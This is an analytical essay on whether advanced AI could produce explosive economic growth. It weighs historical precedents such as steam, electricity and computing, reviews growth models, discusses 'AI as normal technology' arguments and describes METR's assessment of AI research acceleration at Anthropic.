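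The objection that draws most directly on economic history is that computers, electricity, cars and airplanes all left growth per person at about 2 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a good reason to doubt that any given invention, such as fusion power, will speed up growth. But they argue that labor is a special case because it is the most important input and the one that investment cannot increase. Their argument is sound for advanced AI, but the historical objection still applies to AI that only helps people do their jobs better.

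They expect governments to control AI about as imperfectly as they control nuclear weapons, because the economic and military rewards for breaking the restrictions would be so large. As a precedent, they cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government finally repealed them. But England was trying to stop other countries from getting a technology, so the case is weak evidence about whether a country would restrict its own use of one, for instance by requiring a human judge or doctor.

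Land and energy would eventually limit growth. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching these limits, even with no gains in efficiency. At 30 percent a year that would take less than 18 years, so the limits would end a period of explosive growth but not prevent it.

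A more immediate problem is how quickly anyone can build power stations, chip factories and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, peaking near 15, and find it plausible that AI could help an economy expand twice as fast as that peak. But China's record makes rapid growth look easier than it would be here, because China could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed.

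They also try to estimate how often unforeseen bottlenecks appear. After the agricultural era, growth sped up roughly thirtyfold before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events, applied to that single stop, gives a 40 percent probability that a new bottleneck will stop the acceleration before growth rises another tenfold. Their own estimate is considerably lower, partly because the economy's present returns to scale look well above the 0.68 that explosive growth requires.

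Growth could also explode without showing up in GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt this, because official figures have left out little growth so far. For example, counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI that can replace human workers arrives this century, explosive growth before the century ends is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonable. This conclusion depends on the objections tending to be right or wrong together. If the five "unlikely" objections each had a one-in-five chance of being right, and were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be only 33 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because very capable AI would help to overcome most bottlenecks at once. This argument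 is reasonable for engineering problems but less so for regulation, since more powerful AI might frighten governments into stricter rules.

### What has been argued since

The later dispute is less about the mathematics than about whether its assumptions will hold. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth is very unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but agree that standard theory doesn't rule it out. A textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers can produce such growth. They list five conditions that must all hold for it to happen, including fast automation across the whole economy, enough buyers for the extra output, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value, and explosive technical progress from automated research. The last condition is too strict, because the formula for full automation gives 30 percent growth with no technical progress when A is 1.4.

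Other economists have questioned whether more machine research always means more knowledge. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models researchers who make discoveries by combining existing ideas. AI makes the combining easier and draws more teams into research, but in one simulation it also leads researchers to combine ideas that are closer together. Past a certain level of automation, the loss from combining closer ideas outweighs these gains, and further use of AI slows the growth of knowledge. The simulation uses assumed values rather than measurements, so it shows only that the loop could weaken itself.

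There is still no good estimate of whether the full loop, including feedback through the wider economy, meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves that measurement to future work.

### Is advanced AI like a population boom?

If machines can do the work of people, building more of them partly resembles a population boom or a wave of immigration. In the formula for an economy with human workers, doubling the workforce with the same capital raises output by 62 percent, so output per worker falls by 19 percent. Investment then adds buildings and equipment until output has doubled. New machine workers would cause a similar shortage of everything they work with, and they could add to research, as new people can.

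Immigration resembles machine labor more closely than a baby boom does, since immigrants can arrive as trained adults. But immigration moves workers between countries without adding to the world's supply of labor. A developer can train an AI system once, choose the best version, and run as many copies as the available chips allow. This could double a workforce for a fraction of one year's national income, which has never happened with a human population. At Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 per worker, the computing for a machine workforce as large as America's 165 million workers would cost about $2.5 trillion, not including robots.

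However, the supply of computing hardware would limit the number of machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's hardware could run at most 100 million of them. Chip factories and power supplies would determine how fast that number could grow, as birth rates used to do for human workers. A machine workforce would also be more fragile in some ways than a human one, since a power cut or an export ban on chips could idle much of it at once. Copies of one system would probably produce more similar ideas than the same number of people, so each extra copy may add fewer new ideas than an extra person would.

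The biggest difference is that machines need electricity and replacement parts but not food, homes or schools, so most of what they produce is left over for people. If output doubles while the population stays the same, average income doubles, though that doesn't determine who receives the extra income.

Growth may also be harder with a fixed population, because each person has to find uses for far more goods, whereas a larger population can buy more of the same ones. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would be a real obstacle without new inventions. But they argue that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would still multiply output many times over with existing technology.

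### Evidence from one AI company

If AI can speed up research, AI companies should be among the first to see the effect. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

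The main measure, an index of test scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the cause. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

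Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains this with the logic of the semi-endogenous equation. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both labor and computer experiments. If both matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor needed further. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, guesses that the boost to labor must now be about tenfold. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that some estimates in informal polls of Anthropic staff ran as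 high as twelvefold, but METR gave these little weight.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides the research loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks labor supply responds much more strongly than before. Because progress doubled without faster growth in computing power, Davidson also rejects the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labor nearly useless, though the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson writes that whether the loop would keep accelerating on its own "could go either way".

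Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the premise. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If so, Davidson's evidence against a computing bottleneck is also weaker, because the extra labor did not speed up progress by itself.

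Even if the growth of test scores did double, no one knows how much economic output that would correspond to. AI research is also unusually easy to speed up, since much of it is software that researchers can test without building a factory, running a clinical trial or finding customers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and AI systems had not yet carried out major parts of model training on their own. METR's result is therefore better evidence for an earlier arrival of advanced AI than for any particular effect on economic growth afterwards. For growth to explode, AI would also have to raise output enough to pay for many more chips, power stations and robots, and METR did not measure that effect.

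## Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent for explosive growth?

People who expect explosive growth often cite Britain's Industrial Revolution as a precedent. British income per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. Someone in the 1700s might have wrongly dismissed a forecast of this acceleration as absurd. By this argument, our disbelief at growth of 20 or 30 percent a year is no more reliable.

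The argument combines three separate claims: that growth rates can change greatly, that the next change could be about tenfold, and that it could come soon. Britain's history is good evidence for the first, because growth rose in a leading economy that had no richer country to copy and never returned to its medieval rate. The size and speed of Britain's change are harder to apply to AI.

### How large was the change?

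The figure of 15 depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trend lines to yearly estimates of output from 1270 to 1913. The first row of the table gives the usual comparison, and the rows below it give their results.

| Measure and periods | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Multiple | Percentage points added |
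|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, 1252–1652 and 1850–1913 | 0.07% | 1.02% | 15 | 0.95 |
| Income per person, before 1663 and after 1822 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 34 | 1.00 |
| Income per person, 1270–1770 and after 1822 | 0.2% | 1.03% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Income per person, 1707–1822 and after 1822 | 0.27% | 1.03% | 4 | 0.76 |
| Total output, 1477–1781 and 1782–1913 | 0.60% | 2.04% | 3.4 | 1.44 |

The multiple ranges from about 3 to 34 because the earlier growth rates are so close to zero. The 95 percent range for growth before 1663 is 0.00 to 0.06 percent, so the multiple in the second row could be anywhere from 17 to infinity. The average for 1270 to 1770 is higher partly because it includes the Black Death, which killed almost half the population and left income per person 36 percent higher. The increase in the growth rate of income per person varies much less when measured in percentage points,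 at around one point.

Expressing changes in growth as multiples can also make very small changes look large. In Halperin's summary, growth rose from 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year around 1750, to 1 percent around 1870 and then to the modern 2 percent. The first two increases are both tenfold, but the first is 0.09 percentage points and the second is 0.9.

If the next acceleration multiplied today's 2 percent growth in income per person by 15, the rate would be 30 percent a year. If it added one percentage point, the rate would be 3 percent. A single case cannot show whether to multiply or add. Explosive growth is a claim about total output, so the last row of the table is the most relevant, and it shows that Britain's growth rate rose less than fourfold.

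### Measuring the change against ordinary years

The economist Matt Clancy thinks the argument from precedent is overstated. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), he claims that years with growth ten times the long-run average were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began and are much rarer now. Ten times the average of 0.07 percent was only 0.7 percent, which a decent harvest could deliver, while ten times today's 2 percent is 20 percent. People in the 1700s had therefore often seen a year of modern growth, though never a century of it.

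The equation that Crafts and Mills fitted allows a rough check of Clancy's claim about the past. It implies that growth in income per person was typically about 6 percentage points above or below its trend. If those swings followed a bell curve, growth would have exceeded 0.7 percent in more than four years out of ten. The claim is right, though it would also hold for almost any economy with large swings in growth and an average near zero.

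Clancy then turns the comparison into an estimate for today. He measures the British acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth, meaning the typical distance of a year's growth from the average, and applies the same number of standard deviations to modern economies:

new growth rate = present rate + (British acceleration ÷ past standard deviation) × present standard deviation

The result is growth of about 2.8 percent a year for the leading economies, up from 2 percent. At that rate, income doubles in 25 years instead of 35.

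This argument is a good reply to the point about disbelief, since a forecast of 1 percent growth was closer to everyday experience in 1750 than a forecast of 20 percent is now. It is much weaker as a forecast. On the figures from Crafts and Mills, British growth accelerated by 0.95 percentage points, which was less than a sixth of a standard deviation. Measured this way, the Industrial Revolution is smaller than the difference between two ordinary harvests, so the measure omits whatever made it important.

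It leaves out how long the effects last. Crafts and Mills find that yearly shocks were temporary. In their equation, about half of a shock had faded after one year and three quarters after four. The gains from a higher trend growth rate, however, accumulate. After sixty years, people are 85 percent richer if income per person grows at 1.03 percent a year, but 2 percent richer if it grows at 0.03 percent.

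The method also makes the forecast for AI depend on how variable past harvests were. If harvests had been half as variable and the Industrial Revolution had otherwise been the same, its acceleration would count as twice as many standard deviations. The forecast for today would then rise from 2.8 to 3.6 percent, even though nothing about AI had changed. Random errors in the medieval figures lower the forecast, because they make past growth look more variable than it was.

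Volatility is a limited yardstick because it doesn't reliably show how fast an economy could expand. Modern booms give some evidence of this, since firms need workers, materials and equipment to raise output quickly, but a good harvest after a bad one mostly reflects better weather.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) read the same precedent differently in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. Their upper case for AI is an "Industrial Revolution-like" path on which growth per person reaches 4.1 percent in 2100, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. That is close to the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas expect within 10 to 15 years, and far below 30 percent. Choosing among these numbers requires knowing why growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution.

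### How England came to depend less on land

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a 2026 essay, argues that English growth took off because production stopped depending on land. Before coal, most energy came from land, as food for workers, feed for draft animals and wood for fires. England could not make more land, so each additional worker had less of it to work with and added less to output. Coal-fired steam engines supplied power that needed hardly any land.

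The essay draws mainly on Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, who estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. They write output as

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

where Z is land, K is capital, L is labor and A is productivity. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of land rises by 1 percent. They estimate that it was 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution and had fallen to 0.29 by 1860. With α at 0.54, doubling labor and capital on the same land raises output by 38 percent. With α at 0.29, it raises output by 64 percent.

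The evidence for the fall in land's importance comes from rents. After 1760, England's population and capital stock grew very quickly. If land had mattered as much as before, farmers and builders would have bid rents up sharply, but rents rose only modestly. Energy use in England and Wales fits this explanation. It rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850, and coal supplied 96 percent of the increase.

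Accounting for the declining importance of land greatly reduces estimates of productivity growth in the early 19th century. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate growth of 16 percent a decade if they hold α, the importance of land in production, fixed, but 5 percent if they let it fall. The decline in α therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the apparent productivity growth.

The essay also claims that substitution out of land would have been enough by itself to produce the growth that followed. Bouscasse and colleagues make the weaker claim that it explains "much" of the increase, and they also find that the remaining productivity growth more than doubled, from 2 to 5 percent a decade. The division between the two causes depends partly on how they are defined. The steam engine was an invention, and in a simpler model its whole effect would count as productivity growth.

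Another problem is that England probably began to escape the limits of land earlier and more gradually than in the model. In the model, land's importance is constant until 1760, because systematic data on rents and capital begin only then. But coal already provided half of all energy in 1700, before steam engines were in common use.

As further support, the essay cites research by Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke, who found that being near a coalfield helped European cities grow, but only after 1750. It also contrasts steam with the invention of farming, which raised productivity by a similar amount but left people as dependent on land as before. That would explain why farming did not lead to lasting growth in income per person.

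### Could production escape labor in the same way?

Labor is now the important input that investment cannot increase, as land once was. The essay compares the computer age, from 1970 to 2022, to England between 1600 and 1800. In both periods, a new sector grew and produced inventions, but the scarce input still limited the economy. AI would play the role of steam, the technology that let the new sector do without that input.

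The same mechanism drives the growth models of full automation, so the Industrial Revolution is evidence that it can work. It gives less support for a large effect, because England only partly escaped its dependence on land, whose exponent in the production function fell by a little under half over a century.

A similar change for labor can be worked out from the common formula Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7. With a fixed number of workers, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, which gives

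long-run growth = growth rate of A ÷ labor's exponent

If technology, A, improves by 1.4 percent a year and labor's exponent is 0.7, output grows by 1.4/0.7, or 2 percent. If AI cut that exponent by the same proportion as steam cut land's, to about 0.38, long-run growth would rise to 3.7 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require an exponent below 0.05, unless machines also made technology improve faster.

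An escape from labor on the scale of the escape from land would therefore nearly double the growth rate, not multiply it by ten. Advanced AI would by definition go much further, so the precedent does not rule out explosive growth. But anyone who forecasts explosive growth is predicting a more complete escape from labor than England's escape from land. The essay's use of "explosive" can mislead, since trend growth in British output peaked at only about 2.3 percent a year.

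England's growth also settled at a new rate instead of rising without limit. Once land mattered less, the supply of workers and the pace of invention limited growth more. An economy that no longer needed workers might likewise run into shortages of energy, minerals or land.

*Explosive growth from substitution* does not claim that the economy has begun to move away from its dependence on labor. Labor's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, whereas England's shift away from land was already visible in its rents. People also do a far wider range of things than farmland did. Some of the most labor-intensive services, such as health care, grow especially fast as incomes rise and could keep the economy dependent on people.

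The essay reduces the uncertainty to two quantities. The first is how large a share of the economy the AI sector can become, where the sector means all the services that AI systems perform directly. Many people track its growth, but fast growth from a small base is weak evidence of where it will stop. The second is how much human labor the sector needs, including the people who design and make chips, build data centers, generate electricity and write applications. If AI came to dominate the economy while its suppliers still needed many workers, the number of workers would still limit growth.

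According to the essay, nobody has seriously estimated the labor share of this whole supply chain or how it is changing. Researchers could estimate both from present-day data, one industry at a time, without first agreeing on what future AI will be able to do. A steady fall in the labor share would be much better evidence that production is becoming independent of human labor than rapid growth in AI revenue would be. But a low share today would not show that the remaining jobs are easy to automate.

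### Was it sudden or gradual?

The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *The Industrial Revolution* that annual growth in economic efficiency rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. If he is right, an economy can leave a very long period of stagnation within a lifetime.

Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth began earlier. Their method relies on wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. When land is fixed and productivity is constant, more workers mean lower wages. England followed this pattern for more than three centuries. Wages rose when plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have improved in between. After that, population and wages began to rise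 together, which requires higher productivity.

A statistical model of English productivity puts the most likely start of growth at 1600, almost a century before the political reforms of 1688 that some historians credit with securing property rights. The date is uncertain, and the simplest version of the model gives a 73 percent probability that growth began before 1680. But if productivity grew by 2 percent a decade between 1600 and 1800, England's economy grew slowly for two centuries before it sped up.

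Clark's own productivity series shows England no more productive in the middle of the 19th century than in the 15th, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference to an error that created a false drop of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550 in the better-known version of Clark's series.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that economies were not static before the Industrial Revolution. In *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) studied yearly income per person in six European countries. They conclude that sustained growth is recent, but reject the view that there was no long-run growth in living standards before then.

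The rise in growth was also uneven. Crafts and Mills find that British income per person grew by 0.84 percent a year between 1663 and 1707, nearly as fast as in the 19th century, as trade expanded and London became Europe's largest city. Growth then fell to 0.27 percent a year for more than a century. An economist in 1707 could easily have concluded that modern growth had begun, a hundred years too soon, and one in 1800 could have concluded from a lifetime of figures that it was not coming.

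Crafts and Mills chose these turning points by eye, guided by earlier historians, and their method makes the trend bend sharply at each one. They also tried a smoother method, but yearly growth varies so much that the differences in trend it finds between periods are never statistically significant. The data alone are not enough to tell an abrupt change in trend from a gradual one. In their preferred curve for total output, growth rises from the 1780s until 1857, about 75 years.

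AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) explains that the question matters for AI because a break from the earlier growth path would mean that particular inventions can change the course of the whole economy. A very crude check by AI Impacts put the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the long-run trend, but Roodman's fuller test put 19th-century output well above what the earlier trend implied. Roodman's result deserves more weight, and it favors a real break that took several generations.

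The British Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for a tenfold rise in growth within a decade or two, because even on Clark's account the change took about 50 years and left growth near 1 percent. But that pace also reflected how slowly steam power spread, so a technology that developers can copy as software need not take as long. A forecast of much faster change needs its own evidence about how quickly firms can build the machines and put them to work.

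## Why did steam, electricity and computers take so long to show up?

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked between 1850 and 1870. New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to the history site HNN, yet electricity transformed American factories only in the 1920s. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, about 25 years before computers produced a clear surge in American productivity. If advanced AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have decades to adapt. Whether it spreads that slowly depends on what caused each delay and whether the same causes would slow AI.

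### Early steam engines were a poor buy

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured steam's effect by growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. For one technology the calculation is roughly

contribution to growth = (income share × growth of equipment per worker) + gains from cheaper or better equipment

Between 1850 and 1870, income from steam engines outside the railways made up 1.2 percent of British income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives only 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The falling cost of steam power added another 0.06. A technology can grow fast for decades and still contribute little because it starts as a small part of the economy.

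The table adds railways to the steam figures and compares them with computing in the United States, including software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
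| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

British mill owners had good reason to delay switching to steam. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so water power remained competitive. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. The annual cost per horsepower fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

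Most of that fall came from high-pressure steam, which used less than half as much coal as Watt's design but needed much stronger boilers. High-pressure engines were not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

Crafts leaves out spillovers, such as the gains when cheap power lets industries cluster. These were probably negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make the delay look longer. The comparison slightly favours computing over steam, because the American statistics adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds somewhat less than 0.1 points to each of the two parts of computing's contribution, which is too little to change the ranking.

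Steam looks much less important in Crafts's estimates than in the argument that it freed England from its dependence on land, partly because Crafts counts engines and railways but not the coal people burned for heat.

### Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of electricity's delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts and belts that ran through the whole building. Machines had to stand near the shafts, so owners stacked them on several floors. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but left the work unchanged.

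Group drive came next and gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put the machines on one floor in the order that materials passed through them. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafts, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the extra output per worker and per unit of capital more important than the energy saved.

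Factory owners were slow to adopt electricity largely because it was unprofitable to scrap serviceable factories designed for water and steam, according to David in a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity was also expensive until large regional power companies, which had escaped regulation by individual towns, cut their rates during the First World War.

In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) date the productivity gains from electricity to the 1920s. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few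 isolated inventions. In the private economy as a whole, productivity rose by 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year.

Electricity and changes in the labor market both raised productivity growth in American manufacturing. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. They favored high-school graduates, who could learn one new routine after another, and American schools had recently begun to produce many more of them. British factories also electrified quickly, but British manufacturing productivity growth rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year. David and Wright think weaker worker training was one reason.

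The American surge was also short. Manufacturing productivity growth fell back to about 2 percent a year between 1929 and 1937.

### Computers paid off sooner

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers were still a small part of business equipment for most of that decade, providing less than 2 percent of its services in 1979 and about 14 percent by 1990. David and Wright calculate that American computerization in the late 1980s had got about as far as factory electrification had at the start of the twentieth century.

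Labor productivity growth then rose from 1.36 percent a year in 1974–1990 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. Computing's contribution to that growth rose by 1.11 percentage points, slightly more than the whole increase. Somewhat more than half of computing's contribution in 1996–2001 came from firms buying more computers, software and communications equipment, and the rest came from rapid progress in making them.

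In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) puts growth in output per hour at roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after which the surge faded. This pattern fits a one-time rise in the level of productivity better than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. An IMF article (2025) concludes from the even shorter lag for computers that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. That may be true, but it rests on only three cases. The shorter lag may also reflect differences between the technologies, since computing power became cheaper far faster than steam power ever did.

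### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a business costs money before it brings any in. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) cites evidence that manufacturers' productivity follows a J-shape after they adopt new technology. Productivity dips while they adjust, then rises above its old level in the firms that persist.

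Some of the dip can be a measurement error. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 of output a year, and moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million while the workforce stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the new procedures are worth the $1 million they cost, the firm has exchanged those sales for an investment of equal value, which national statistics mostly don't count.

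Later, the redesign raises the 100 workers' output to $11 million. Measured productivity is 22 percent above its low point, but part of that rise is the return on the uncounted investment. Across a whole economy, the statistics understate productivity growth while firms are increasing this kind of investment, and overstate it once firms cut back and collect the returns.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for a slow start, but it could fit almost any disappointing productivity figure, since a useless technology also costs money at first. Showing that a dip reflects investment takes other evidence, such as firms that reorganized early and are now ahead of their competitors.

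David and Wright similarly warn against treating the dynamo's history as proof that a surge must follow a slow start. That history is a good reason not to give up on a technology that starts slowly, but plenty of other technologies started slowly and stayed unimportant. The outcome depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The fullest case that AI will follow the older pattern is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they expect people to stay in control of it.

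*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from adoption. Its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divides adoption into individuals learning to use a product and organizations or laws changing to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Individuals tend to adapt slowly but predictably, whereas institutions can stay stuck for decades. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it.

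This argument holds even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so better systems cannot remove them. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast and leaves the slow parts unchanged. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents without anyone being better off.

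They reject the usual evidence that AI is spreading at record speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI, its developer, released models that reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of users were using one on a given day. Getting access to a tool is much easier than changing how one works. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they show early adoption, not current use.

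Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves their successors. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

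Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) took much the same position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly while people and organizations set the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think such bottlenecks should be reformed, for instance by testing drugs faster. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, because METR measured well-specified tasks.

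Critics mainly object that a slow arrival does not make the result ordinary. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the only real disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can do.

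The critics are right that the speed of a change and its eventual size are separate questions. Electric motors took 40 years to transform factories, but the factories still needed workers afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor picture a world in which people increasingly supervise AI for a living, and they decline to predict what comes after that. Their evidence therefore helps us judge how long advanced AI might take to arrive, but is little help in judging whether human labor would then keep its value.

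In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that people usually choose analogies with reassuring endings, such as the nuclear arms race. The same could be said of steam and electricity, whose delays seem harmless partly because we know how things turned out.

### AI in the statistics so far

AI has had a large effect on investment and what appears to be a small one on productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports a sharp rise in spending on data centers and their chips. Its analysis dates mostly from June 2026. Memory chips and other inputs have become expensive enough to push up overall inflation. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on productivity across the economy appears small, and the effects on jobs appear small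 and mixed.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Barr cites a Census Bureau survey in which 17 percent of all firms, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, reported using AI in December 2025. In a survey of mostly large firms by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent had used AI in at least one part of the business, but most of these were still experimenting or running pilots. That is roughly the stage factory owners were at when they tried out an electric motor on the old shafts.

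American productivity has grown faster than usual since about 2020, but Carollo and colleagues trace most of this to causes that came before generative AI. Barr names two of them: a shortage of workers that led firms to buy labor-saving equipment, and a wave of new businesses.

Frey thinks even the headline figures overstate current productivity growth. Labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. After the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of running workers and machines harder in good times, growth over the year was only 0.2 percent.

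The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a single quarter's growth, annualized, and the other covers a full year. Frey calls both labor productivity, but the San Francisco Fed is best known for adjusting total factor productivity in this way. If the 0.2 percent is total factor productivity, it also excludes any gains from workers having more equipment. Either way, the figures show no sign of an AI boom by the end of 2025.

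The more recent figure, GDP growth of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, doesn't show one either. GDP includes data center construction, so it can rise before AI makes anyone else more productive.

Frey expects AI's gains to be smaller than even those of the computer boom because of what he calls a verification tax. Unlike a spreadsheet, which calculates reliably, an AI system can produce a convincing legal brief with made-up citations, so someone has to check its work. The gain is the time saved drafting minus the time spent checking. In one large study, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14 percent more productive, and their answers were fairly easy to check. In another trial, AI tools made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower on their own projects.

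The programmers used tools from early 2025. Carollo and colleagues note that newer models complete longer and longer software tasks, so the trial is a poor guide to programming now. The tax would shrink further if AI became reliable enough to check its own work.

### Which delays could AI shorten?

High costs slowed the adoption of steam for decades, but they are a much smaller obstacle for AI. A horsepower of steam in 1910 still cost a fifth of what it had in 1830. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, efficiency would increase fivefold in about 18 months.

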